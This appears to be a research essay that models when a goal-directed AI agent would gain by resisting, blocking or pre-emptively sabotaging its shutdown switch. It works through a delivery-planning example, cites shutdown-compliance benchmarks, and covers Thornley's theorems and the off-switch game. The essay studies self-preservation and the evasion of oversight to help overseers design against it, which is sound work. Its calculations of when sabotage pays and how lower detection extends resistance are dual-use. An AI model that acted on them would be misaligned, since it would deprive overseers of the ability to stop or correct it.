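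The agent might also want to guard the schedule. Suppose the vans leave five hours after it finishes planning, and there is a 1% chance that someone accidentally deletes the file before then. An agent that is still running could restore it. The schedule is worth 0.95, so staying on is worth 0.0095 before rent. At the full rent, five hours would cost 0.25, and the agent would not stay on. But watching a file takes little computing. If it costs only 0.001 an hour, the agent gains 0.0045 by staying on after it has finished planning, and it loses that gain if the overseer shuts it down.

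Diminishing returns do not reduce this last stake. As the schedule improves, the residual gain shrinks, but the value of guarding the schedule grows because there is more to lose. The firm can reduce this stake by keeping a backup. If the backup cuts the chance of losing the schedule to one in 100,000, guarding it is worth about 0.00001, far less than the 0.005 that would be lost by doing so. Staying on to watch the schedule is then no longer worthwhile, even though the agent still can't be certain that it is safe.

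## How much does a usable partial product lower the stakes of being stopped?

Suppose again that computer time is free, so the delivery agent gains from working right up to the planned end. How much it would lose from a shutdown depends on the shape of its performance profile. Compare the delivery agent with two other agents, each halfway through a ten-hour run that ends with a product worth 1.

The first agent is putting up a temporary bridge. Half a bridge is useless, so the agent has produced no value yet and has the full 1 at stake. It would still have 1 at stake a minute before finishing. The second agent copies addresses from paper forms into a database at a steady pace, and every entry is equally useful. It has done half the forms, so it has produced 0.5 and has 0.5 at stake. The delivery agent already has a schedule worth 0.993 and has e^(−5) − e^(−10), or about 0.007, at stake, which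 is roughly 1/150 of what the bridge builder would lose.

The database is usable at every moment, but a shutdown halfway through still loses half the value it would have had when finished. The delivery agent loses little because it produces nearly all of its product's value in the first few hours.

With diminishing returns, no hour adds more than the hour before it, so the share of the value still to come is at most the share of the time still to come. An agent halfway through a run therefore has at most half the total value at stake. The steady copying job is the worst case, with exactly half at stake, because every hour adds the same amount. This limit does little to lower the stakes if the planned end is very far away, because most of the time is still to come.

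### Many small increments

Take an agent whose product is worth

Q(t) = ln(1 + t)

after t hours, on a scale that no longer stops at 1. Its marginal value is 1/(1 + t) per hour, which falls steadily towards zero. After 99 hours the product is worth ln 100, about 4.6, and another hour adds only about 0.01. An overseer might reasonably think the work is as good as finished.

If the agent continues to t = 9,999, the product is worth ln 10,000, about 9.2. The remaining work adds 4.6, as much as all the work so far. Each increment is tiny, but there are 9,900 of them and they shrink slowly. The agent gains another 0.69 each time 1 + t doubles, however long it has already been working, so without a deadline the remaining gain has no upper limit.

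An agent can have a lot to lose by being stopped even if its utility function has a ceiling, as a sensible one would, since no delivery schedule is infinitely good. If we stretch the delivery agent's curve by a factor of 1,000, so that Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/1000), the best product is still worth 1. After 1,000 hours, each further hour adds less than 0.0004, about a tenth of what the original agent gains in its sixth hour. But if the slower agent's planned end is far off, being stopped at that point would still lose it 0.37.

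What matters is whether the sum of the remaining increments is small. That depends on how quickly they shrink as well as on how large the next one is. Suppose each hour adds at most a fraction r of what the previous hour added, with r below 1. Then all the remaining hours together add at most

(gain from the next hour) / (1 − r).

For the delivery agent, r is about 0.37, so the remainder is at most 1.6 times the next hour's gain. For the stretched curve, r is 0.999, and the remainder can be a thousand times the next hour's gain. For the logarithmic curve, r rises towards 1 as the work continues and eventually exceeds any fixed value below 1, so the formula gives no limit on the remainder.

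### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline limits how much an agent can still gain, and so how much it can lose by being stopped. With diminishing returns, the remaining gain can't exceed the current marginal value multiplied by the hours left. The logarithmic agent at t = 99 gains 0.01 an hour, so with ten hours left it would lose at most 0.1 by being stopped (the exact figure is 0.095). With a hundred hours left, it would lose 0.69.

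Discounting later value has a similar effect. Suppose people use the product while the agent improves it, and each improvement is worth 1% less to the agent for every hour before it arrives. The residual gain at t = 99 is then about 0.6, even with no deadline. At 0.1% an hour, it is about 2.0. A patient agent therefore has much more to lose from being stopped than an impatient one with the same product and prospects.

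The result is different if the agent hands over the product only once, because waiting then lowers the value of the whole product, including the part already made. If that value falls by 1% an hour, the logarithmic agent does best by handing it over after about 28 hours. By t = 99, it would gain nothing by continuing.

### What a pause costs

A pause of length x before a fixed deadline T leaves the agent with T − x hours of work instead of T. If it can pick up where it left off, the pause costs it

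Q(T) − Q(T − x).

A paused agent loses only the value of its last stretch of work, whenever the pause comes. Suppose the overseer pauses the delivery agent for one hour at t = 1, in a run that ends at t = 10. The agent still does the next hour's work, worth 0.233, but an hour later. It loses the tenth hour of work, which would have added 0.00008. If it were permanently shut down at t = 1, it would lose 0.37, more than 4,000 times as much.

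The table compares the two kinds of interruption for ten-hour runs, each scaled so that the finished product is worth 1.

| Profile | In hand after 5 hours | Lost in a shutdown at 5 hours | Lost in a one-hour pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.747 | 0.253 | 0.040 |
| Delivery schedule | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00008 |

The bridge builder loses everything in a one-hour pause because it needs all ten hours before a fixed deadline. With an hour to spare, it would lose nothing. Planning in contracts of doubling length can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the deadline falls at 15 hours, just as the eight-hour contract finishes, a one-minute pause leaves the firm with the result of the four-hour contract. On the delivery agent's curve, that is a loss of 0.018, far more than a minute's work is normally worth so late in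 the night.

An agent also has to judge whether a pause will be temporary. If the delivery agent, five hours into its ten-hour run, believes there is a 10% chance that nobody will restart it, its expected loss from a one-hour pause rises from 0.00008 to about 0.0007. Around nine-tenths of that loss comes from the possibility of a permanent shutdown. An agent therefore has much less reason to mind a pause if its overseer reliably restarts the agents he pauses.

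### Which shapes do real tasks have?

Route planning is close to the running example. In *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran several tour-planning programs on 32 problems with 10,000 to 40,000 stops each and recorded how much longer the tours were than the best known ones.

| Program | After 30 minutes | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
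|---|---|---|---|
| EAX, a genetic algorithm | 0.0080% | 0.0042% | 0.0031% |
| NLKH, a neural network combined with local search | 0.1266% | 0.0986% | 0.0783% |

If the best known tour were 1,000 kilometres long, stopping after half an hour instead of two hours would leave EAX's tour about 49 metres longer and NLKH's about 480 metres longer. Assuming the agent's utility is roughly proportional to distance, the stakes are very small in both cases.

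The curves flatten more slowly than an exponential, though. EAX cut its excess nearly in half between 30 minutes and one hour. At that rate it would have reached about 0.0012% after two hours, but it was still at 0.0031%. NLKH gained 0.028 percentage points the first time its running time doubled and 0.020 the next, which is fairly close to a logarithmic curve, where every doubling brings the same gain. The slower flattening matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the remaining gain can't exceed the distance to the shortest possible tour, whatever the shape of the curve.

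In *KAYROS*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) gave four delivery-planning programs an hour on each of 212 problems in which travel times vary over the day. They scored each program throughout the hour by comparing its best schedule so far with the best known one. The score is 0 when the two are equally good and 1 when the program has no schedule yet. Their own program, also called KAYROS, averaged about 0.0084 over the hour. Its final routes took 0.84% longer than the best known ones, which is about 0.0042 on the same scale. Shutting it down at a random moment of the hour, rather than letting it finish, would therefore worsen its score by roughly 0.004 on average.

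Part of that small loss comes from the period before any partial product exists. Even an anytime task can begin as an all-or-nothing one. On one group of problems with 1,000 customers, KAYROS needed about a minute on average to start up and load the data, which accounts for about three-quarters of the group's average score. On the six largest problems that Liu and colleagues tried, with more than 40,000 stops, no program could reliably produce a good tour within half an hour.

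The weakest program in the KAYROS comparison, jsprit, finished 51.3% above the best known schedules. Rascoussier and colleagues explain that jsprit sends every vehicle out as early as possible, while the scoring rewards schedules that wait for better traffic. More time wouldn't have corrected that mismatch, so an overseer shouldn't conclude from the gap that jsprit had much left to gain. The residual gain is what the agent itself can still add, which may be far less than what a better agent could.

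### Tasks for language models

Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to language models in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*. They cut off a model's written reasoning at a series of fixed lengths and asked it to answer from what it had so far. For trip planning, the score was the percentage of the traveller's constraints that the plan met. Grok-3 averaged 66.8 across the cut-off points and reached 74.7 at the last one, so stopping it at a random cut-off gave a score about 11% below the final one on average. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it averaged 11.1 and reached 24.0, a loss of about 54%.

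The delivery agent would lose 10% on average if it were shut down at a random moment in a ten-hour run, and the copying agent would lose 50%. Trip planning therefore looks like the running example, while the mathematics looks slightly worse than steady copying. Each mathematical answer is right or wrong, so the curve is smooth only because it averages many problems. On a single problem, a model that can detect whether it has found the answer has almost everything left to gain until it finds it, and nothing afterward.

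Such tests can make the partial product look better than it is. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, forced models to stop reasoning early and found that accuracy mostly rose with the share of reasoning completed, as it should in an anytime task. But on hard problems, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In those cases, the score for an early interruption includes work done after it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were trying to avoid a shutdown.

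Longer tasks vary even more. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested language-model agents on AI research tasks, reports that most gains came early and that performance typically levelled off after about nine hours. This comes closest to the hopeful case, in which a late shutdown loses little. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested whether agents could write useful training tasks for other models. One agent scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The extra time mainly helped the agent adjust the difficulty, which it could do only by running the other model on a draft and seeing how often that model succeeded. These were separate runs, so they don't show exactly what the longer run had produced after 45 minutes. If its work was worth about 0.18 by then, a shutdown at that point would have lost two-thirds of the final value.

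Some work also produces little value at first. In *PaperBench* (2025), human experts and an AI agent tried to reproduce the results of published AI research. The experts' scores rose little in the first hours, perhaps because they were still reading, but they overtook the agent after 24 hours. Someone stopped after three hours of reading has almost no partial product and nearly all the value still to come. Value can build up at very different rates for different workers on the same task, so an overseer can't judge the stakes of stopping one from the task description.

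How much an agent gains from continuing also depends on its capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models on seven benchmarks and found that newer ones usually did better with large compute budgets, where they could solve harder problems. An overseer who measures where one model levels off may therefore underestimate how much its successor would lose by being stopped at the same point.

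*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides the closest thing to a measured logarithmic profile. It followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write, and their solutions kept improving throughout. The paper measures progress with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten times as many attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating the best of the smaller set. The agents' later progress was also no faster than logarithmic.

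A steady rise in Elo is weaker evidence that an agent has a large stake in continuing than it seems. Elo measures how often one solution beats another, not by how much. A route one metre shorter than the old one beats it every time, so an agent could keep raising its Elo score while adding almost nothing to the value of the product.

More work can even make the product worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made agents continue when they tried to finish, and found that performance often levelled off or fell. An agent loses nothing by working longer if it saves its best version and can recognize it. If it can't tell which version is best, its residual gain can be negative, and an agent that knew this would prefer to be stopped.

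### When the product needs delivery or upkeep

All these figures assume that the partial product keeps its value after the agent stops. Suppose the delivery agent keeps its schedule in working memory and sends it to the drivers only at the planned end. A shutdown at five hours then leaves the firm with no schedule, even though the agent had already produced a very good one. The agent again has the full value at stake, like the bridge builder.

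A schedule may also go out of date. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, modelled decisions whose value falls the longer they are delayed. *Time-Critical Reasoning* separates urgency, where each delay takes away more value, from a deadline, where delay takes away little or no value up to a certain point and a great deal after it. An undelivered schedule can have both problems, since its value may fall through the night as traffic forecasts change and disappears once the vans have left.

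Suppose the vans leave at T = 10, and a schedule that nobody updates loses value at a continuous rate of 10% an hour. While the agent runs, it keeps the schedule current. If it is shut down at time t, it loses

R(t) + Q(t) × (1 − e^(−0.1(T − t))).

At five hours the first term is 0.007 and the second is 0.39. The total is about 0.40, almost sixty times the figure from the performance profile alone, and nearly all of it comes from upkeep. Like the risk of accidental deletion, this stake grows as the schedule improves.

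An overseer can shrink both losses without changing the agent's goals. If the agent saves each improved schedule where the dispatcher can find it, a shutdown no longer prevents delivery. If an ordinary program then updates the saved schedule with each new traffic forecast, the second term disappears as well, and the agent again loses 0.007.

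## When does the cost of resisting outweigh what is left to gain?

Up to this point, the delivery agent could resist shutdown without giving anything up, so a gain of 0.007 was reason enough. Few real attempts to stay switched on would be like that, because they would take time, they might fail, and the overseer might notice.

### Three ways an attempt can end

Suppose the agent has worked for t hours when the overseer orders it to shut down permanently. The agent tries to block the command, which lowers the agent's utility by c whatever happens next. The attempt can end in three ways.

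| Result | Chance | Value of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent blocks the command and finishes the work | s | Q(T) |
| The attempt fails harmlessly | 1 − s − d | Q(t) |
| The overseer discovers the attempt and discards the schedule | d | 0 |

The expected utility of resisting is therefore

s × Q(T) + (1 − s − d) × Q(t) − c.

Since Q(T) is Q(t) + R(t), this equals

Q(t) + s × R(t) − d × Q(t) − c.

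Complying is worth Q(t), so resisting pays when

s × R(t) > c + d × Q(t).

This is the resistance condition. Its left side is the agent's expected gain, and its right side is the direct cost plus the expected loss of the schedule the agent already has.

The break-even point is the working time after which resisting no longer pays. If the best attainable schedule is worth 1 and the planned end is far off, R(t) is 1 − Q(t), and the two sides balance when

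Q(t) = (s − c) / (s + d).

This formula doesn't depend on the shape of the performance profile, which only determines how long the agent takes to reach that value. The table below sets s at 0.5 and compares the delivery agent with a slower one whose profile is Q(t) = 1 − 1/(1 + t). The slower agent's product is worth 0.5 after one hour, 0.9 after nine hours and 0.99 after 99.

| Direct cost, c | Chance of discovery, d | Value in hand at break-even | Delivery agent | Slower agent |
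|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.980 | 3.9 hours | 49 hours |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.998 | 6.2 hours | 499 hours |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.833 | 1.8 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.817 | 1.7 hours | 4.5 hours |

The break-even point comes earlier when the deadline is nearer, because less work remains. If the vans leave after five hours, the delivery agent's first break-even figure falls from 3.9 hours to 3.6.

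The risk of losing the schedule deters the agent much sooner than the direct costs do. As the night goes on, the agent has less to gain by continuing and more to lose if it is caught. After five hours, resisting offers an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.007, or about 0.0034, while a 10% chance of losing the schedule means an expected loss of 0.099, about thirty times as much. A 0.4% chance of discovery would be enough to make the agent comply.

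A usable partial product therefore helps the overseer in two ways. The agent loses less if it is stopped, and it has something to protect. The bridge builder has nothing of value to forfeit halfway through its run, so the threat of discarding its work does not deter it, and it resists whenever s exceeds c. The agent that copies addresses for ten hours is an intermediate case. With c = 0 and d = 0.1, it resists until it has done five-sixths of the forms, about 8.3 hours into the run.

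The threat also has to be credible. Throwing away a schedule worth 0.99 hurts the firm as well as the agent, so the overseer may prefer to shut the agent down and use the schedule anyway. If the agent expects this, it will set d to zero, however likely it is to be caught. The overseer does have a good reason to discard the schedule, since he may not trust the work of an agent that has tampered with its own controls.

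*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out a similar comparison in words. It mainly concerns AI systems that might try to take over the world, but also covers milder cases such as interfering with shutdown. Whether an attempt is rational depends on how much the system values its best harmless alternative, how much it values success, how likely success is, and how much it dislikes both failing and the means it would have to use. For the delivery agent, the first three are Q(t), Q(T) and s, and the agent dislikes failure because it may lose the schedule. A dislike of the means would add to c, but an agent that cares only about the schedule has no such dislike.

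### What counts as a cost

Thornley points out that manipulating a shutdown button usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its task. He says this gives the agent "resource-preserving reasons" to leave the button alone. Like the rent on the computer, these resources matter to the agent only as far as its own utility depends on them.

Lost working time is a weak deterrent once the command has arrived, because the agent would lose that time anyway by complying. Suppose the vans leave after five hours, the command comes at three hours, and the agent needs an hour to block it. If the attempt works, the agent has one hour left for planning, and the schedule reaches 0.982 instead of 0.993. Complying would leave the schedule at 0.950, so with a 0.5 chance of success, the attempt still has an expected gain of 0.5 × (0.982 − 0.950), or about 0.016.

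The calculation changes if no command has arrived. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that one is about to arrive. If it keeps planning, it can expect 0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.950 = 0.989. If it spends an hour making certain that no command can get through, it ends with 0.982. The agent does better to keep planning, because it would lose more from the hour's delay than it would gain from blocking a possible command.

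If the vans have to wait for the agent, delay also lowers the value of the finished part. If that value falls by 1% an hour, an hour's delay after five hours reduces it by about 0.01, which is more than all the remaining work could add.

Lost trust is harder to quantify. An overseer who catches an agent resisting shutdown will probably give it less freedom afterwards, but this matters to the agent only if it cares about what happens afterwards. An agent that cares only about a single night's schedule loses nothing if the overseer distrusts it tomorrow. The bounded tasks that Drexler recommends remove an agent's reason to survive beyond the end of the task and also its reason to protect its reputation.

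An agent that faces a short pause has more to lose by resisting. If the overseer wants to pause the delivery agent for an hour at t = 3, and the vans leave at five hours, the agent loses 0.012 by complying. With even odds of success, resisting has an expected gain of 0.006. A 10% chance that the overseer will find out, shut the agent down and discard the schedule adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.982, or 0.098. The agent does better to accept the pause because this loss is much larger than the gain.

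### Costs may fall as agents become more capable

A cost of 0.01 stops the delivery agent from resisting after about four hours, but a more capable agent might find a way to resist at lower cost. Each tenfold cut in c delays the delivery agent's break-even point by only 2.3 hours, but it multiplies the slower agent's break-even time by about ten. If the cost falls from 0.01 to 0.001 after 49 hours, the slower agent will resist for another 450 hours, even though its next hour of work adds less than 0.0004 and an overseer might think it stopped caring about shutdown long ago.

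The cost of resisting could even be negative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that gets the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. If avoiding the shutdown button has even a small cost, the agent lets people shut it down. But it might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources, which would give avoiding shutdown a slight benefit and make c negative in the resistance condition. The agent would then resist even with a residual gain of exactly zero, as long as nothing else was at risk.

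How far the cost of resisting will fall is an open question. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic arguments about AI takeover assume a system so powerful that taking over is nearly "free". In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can repeatedly check that the paperclip exists. This is rational only if the takeover uses up almost nothing else that the AI values. The paper contrasts this AI with a person who wants to make a paperclip and also spend the week with family. Taking over the world would make the paperclip a little more certain, but it would mean a month away from home, so the person stays. This conflict disappears only if the person is powerful enough to take over the world and still spend the week with family.

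Greater capability also changes the left side of the condition. If the delivery agent worked ten times as fast, its schedule would be worth 0.98 after 23 minutes, and a cost of 0.01 would deter it from then on. If its cost of resisting also fell to 0.001, the break-even point would come after 37 minutes, far earlier than the original 3.9 hours. For the slower agent, the two changes almost cancel out, and the break-even point stays at about 50 hours. Greater capability therefore makes late resistance a bigger concern for work that keeps yielding small improvements over a long time than for work that is nearly finished early on.

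Lowering c also does little if the overseer is still likely to notice. With a 10% chance of discovery, cutting c from 0.01 to zero moves the delivery agent's break-even point only from 1.7 hours to 1.8. To resist for much longer, the agent would also have to get better at hiding. With c at zero and a 1% chance of discovery, its break-even point would be 3.9 hours.

### Acting before the command arrives

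An agent that can foresee shutdown can disable the switch at the start of the night, when all its work is still ahead. In that case, it compares the cost of resisting with everything it expects to lose through interruptions over the whole run.

Suppose the run lasts five hours, and an interruption may come at any moment at a constant rate of 0.1 an hour. The chance that none has come by time t is e^(−0.1t). An interruption at time t takes away R(t), so the expected loss is

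∫₀⁵ 0.1 × e^(−0.1t) × R(t) dt.

For the delivery agent, this expected loss is about 0.088. About two-thirds of it comes from possible interruptions in the first hour, when the schedule is still poor. An agent with an all-or-nothing task worth 1 loses everything if it is interrupted before the end. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.5), so its expected loss is about 0.39.

At the start of the run, an attempt to disable the switch that has an even chance of working is worth half as much as one that is certain to work, or 0.044 for the delivery agent and 0.197 for the all-or-nothing agent. Both would therefore make the attempt at a cost of 0.01. The same cost would deter the delivery agent four hours into the run, but by then it might already have disabled the switch.

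Even so, the agent does better to wait if it can block a shutdown command just as well when one arrives, because it may never need to resist. With s at 0.5 and c at 0.01 in both cases, waiting is worth about 0.041 to the delivery agent, and acting at the start is worth 0.034 after subtracting c. If a last-minute attempt would work only 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.032, so the agent acts at the start. Early action might well be more reliable in practice, since a shutdown command can take effect before the agent has time to respond.

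An agent that acts early also has more to lose if the overseer catches it. Once a command for permanent shutdown has arrived, the agent will lose its future work unless it resists, so discovery can take away only the schedule it has already made. At the start of the night it has no schedule, but it can expect one worth 0.905 if it leaves the switch alone. If discovery means being shut down before it produces anything, a 10% chance of discovery means an expected loss of 0.09. That is twice the 0.044 it could gain from sabotage, so it leaves the switch alone. Sabotage would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below about one in twenty. The all-or-nothing agent has an expected loss of 0.061 and a possible gain of 0.197, so it still sabotages the switch.

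Planning ahead therefore weakens the claim that the cost of resisting decides whether an agent resists, but less so when a partly finished task is still useful. To deter the delivery agent, an overseer has to watch the switch from the beginning, when he might think the agent has no reason to touch it.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives a similar threshold for a hypothetical AI that earns the same reward at every step for as long as it runs. At each step there is a chance p that people will shut it down. It can remove their control for good at a one-off cost, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. Measured in steps of reward, the highest cost worth paying is

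γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of an unthreatened future that starts one step later, because the attempt to resist takes a step. The second is the value of continuing under the threat of shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 steps of reward. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it is about 3.74 steps.

These figures are large because the reward never diminishes and the attempt can't fail. The delivery agent would give up at most 0.088 at the start of its run, even if it were certain to succeed. It produces that much in its first five and a half minutes of work.

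### Patience and the price an agent will pay

In Saklakov's model, an agent that discounts the future less will pay more to avoid shutdown. Thornley proves a related result for agents that need not maximize expected utility. His third theorem drops the assumption that manipulating the button has no effect on the rest of the agent's work. It keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness from the earlier theorems, and it measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step with a number, the utility of that step. It adds two conditions:

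- If two courses of events have the same utility at every step, and someone presses the button at the same step in both, the agent is indifferent between them (Pareto Indifference).
- The agent would accept a loss of e at an earlier step for a gain of k × e at a later one, and it would refuse a gain of e at the earlier step if this meant losing l × e at the later one (Patience).

The proof compares a run that continues with one that is identical until a shutdown ends it before the later step. Suppose the agent prefers to continue. By Patience, there is a third run it likes even better, in which it gives up e early on and gets k × e more later. By Transitivity, it prefers this third run to the one that ends in shutdown, so it would sacrifice e early on to avoid the shutdown and collect the later gain. If it prefers the shutdown instead, the same reasoning shows that it would forgo an early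 gain of e to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be. A more patient agent will therefore make a larger early sacrifice to secure a later gain or avoid a later loss of a given size.

In Thornley's example, a useful fact-discovering agent should be patient enough to prefer finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and none at the next step. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after one more step in which it finds nothing. The agent would therefore give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown, if it could then find 101 at the next step.

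Thornley concludes that we can't count on powerful agents to leave their shutdown buttons alone just because interfering would use up resources. An agent has to be patient to be useful, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up to interfere. But his theorem is about what an agent would prefer if certain courses of events were available, and it doesn't show that they are available in any particular task. The agent in the example still has 101 facts to find, whereas the delivery agent has only 0.007 left to gain after five hours. Even if the delivery agent doesn't discount the future at all, it won't give up more than 0.007 to continue.

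Patience makes almost no difference to this agent. If it discounted later improvements by 1% an hour, its residual gain after five hours would fall only from 0.00674 to 0.00667, because most of the remaining improvement comes within the next hour or two. Patience makes a large difference to the agent with the logarithmic profile. After 99 hours, with no deadline and even odds of success, that agent would give up as much as 0.3 to resist if it discounted by 1% an hour, and as much as 1.0 if it discounted by 0.1%. Thornley's trade-off between patience and the ease of shutdown is therefore strong for work whose gains arrive slowly and very weak for work that is almost done.

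The theorem also compares courses of events that are certain to happen, so it leaves out the chance that an attempt to resist fails or makes the agent lose its existing product. Thornley says the key question for an approach based on impatience is whether people can keep the actual costs of manipulation higher than the agent will accept. This gets easier every hour with the delivery agent, which will give up as much as 0.5 to resist a shutdown command at the start, but no more than 0.0034 after five hours.

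### Do agents resist less as the work nears its end?

For a task with diminishing returns, the resistance condition predicts that an agent will resist early interruptions and accept late ones. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on timing in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off recorded runs of AI agents on software tasks at different points, inserted a shutdown request and recorded how the agent responded. They ran 63,000 trials across seven language models and three sets of tasks.

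On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the rate of non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a run to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%. In recorded sessions with real developers, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

Only the Terminal-Bench result falls towards the end, and diminishing returns explain little of that fall. Much of it comes from one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, whose rate dropped from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called the request suspicious less often.

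A bug fix may not have the performance profile of a delivery schedule, which could explain why the rise on SWE-bench seems to contradict the prediction. In one case, Kimi K3 asked to postpone a shutdown on the grounds that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". If an unsubmitted fix is useless, the agent is like the bridge builder a minute before the bridge is finished, with the whole value at stake and very little work left. However, a model's stated reason may not be what caused its response. Biyani and colleagues also measured position in the task by counting messages, which doesn't show how much of the work was done.

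The low rates of noncompliance are more informative than their timing. None of the requests threatened a penalty for refusing, so an agent that cared only about its task and saw no other risk would have refused whenever it had anything left to gain. The models failed to comply in only 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks, so most of them didn't behave in these tests like the single-minded maximizer that the resistance condition describes.

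## Does a request to stop change the answer when little is left to gain?

So far the delivery agent has treated a shutdown command as an obstacle, like a power cut it might be able to prevent. But an overseer usually has a reason for sending one. The firm may have lost tomorrow's contract, a colleague may need the computer urgently, or the overseer may have spotted a fault in the schedule. An agent that wanted what was best for the overseer would learn something from the command, and might no longer want to continue.

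### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much its planned action is worth to them. This unknown value is U, and switching off has a value of zero. For the delivery agent, the action is to keep planning, and U is how much better off the overseer is if the agent keeps planning than if it stops now.

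The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. This yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing its plan and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The game attaches no cost to disabling the switch, so resisting is free.

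If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U, deferring is worth

E[π(U) × U],

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The robot defers if this is more than E[U], the value of acting without asking, and also more than 0.

Suppose the human never makes a mistake, and so allows the action whenever U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is then never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's veto removes all the bad cases and none of the good ones. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good gains something by waiting, because the human would stop the action if it turned out to be bad.

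This works only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning struck the robot at random, the robot would survive with some probability p whether or not its action was good. Waiting for the lightning would be worth p × E[U], which can't exceed the better of acting and switching off. The delivery agent in the earlier examples was in this position, because it cared only about the schedule and the overseer's command gave it no information about the schedule's value.

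The robot also has to be unsure of U. If it knows U exactly, waiting can't improve its decision and does harm if the human might choose wrongly. But the robot can be unsure of U even if it knows the human's preferences perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it could still lack some key fact, and so choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous.

### When the human can be wrong

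Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool on his own. The car knows what it is supposed to do, but the toddler has little idea whether it is doing it, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch.

To see how human error affects a small gain, suppose the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, however much is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the value of deferring for this kind of human and for any beliefs the robot might have. Let G be the average of U when we count every negative value as zero, and L the average size of the losses when we count every positive value as zero. Then

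value of continuing without asking = G − L

value of deferring = 0.9 × G − 0.1 × L.

By deferring, the robot avoids nine-tenths of the losses, L, and gives up a tenth of the gains, G. If continuing looks worthwhile on average, the robot defers when L is more than a ninth of G.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m. The standard deviation measures how unsure the robot is, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

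| Mean, m | Standard deviation | Chance that stopping is better | Value of deferring | Value of continuing after a request to stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.15 | Continue |
| 0.01 | 1 | almost 50% | 0.32 | −0.63 | Defer |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | practically zero | 0.009 | 0.01 | Continue |

When m is 1, the robot does slightly better by going ahead, since 1 is more than 0.97. It expects the human to tell it to stop about 23% of the time, and more than a third of those requests would be mistakes. After a request, it would still expect to do some good by continuing.

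When m is 0.01 and the standard deviation is still 1, the robot hardly knows whether continuing helps or harms. Only one request to stop in ten would be a mistake, and a request lowers the expected value of continuing from 0.01 to −0.63. The robot defers because deferring is worth 0.32, more than thirty times as much as going ahead.

If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.001 while m stays at 0.01, the robot is practically certain that continuing is better, so it regards any request to stop as one of the human's mistakes. Deferring would lose a tenth of the gain without preventing any loss. The robot therefore continues for a gain of 0.01, just as it did for a gain of 1.

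When the gain is small, the robot therefore defers only if the uncertainty is large relative to that gain. With a 10% error rate, it defers when m is less than about 0.86 standard deviations. This limit rises to about 1.7 with a 1% error rate and falls to about 0.44 with a 25% error rate. Multiplying m and the standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the choice, as expected for a maximizer.

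A fixed error rate is generous to the human when little is at stake. People seldom mistake a disaster for a success, but they may well fail to notice the difference between a schedule worth 0.993 and one worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a human who errs mostly over unimportant choices, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. For normally distributed beliefs, they found that the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

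(standard deviation)² × (average slope of π) − |m| × (chance that the human overrules the robot).

The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to allow good actions than bad ones. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

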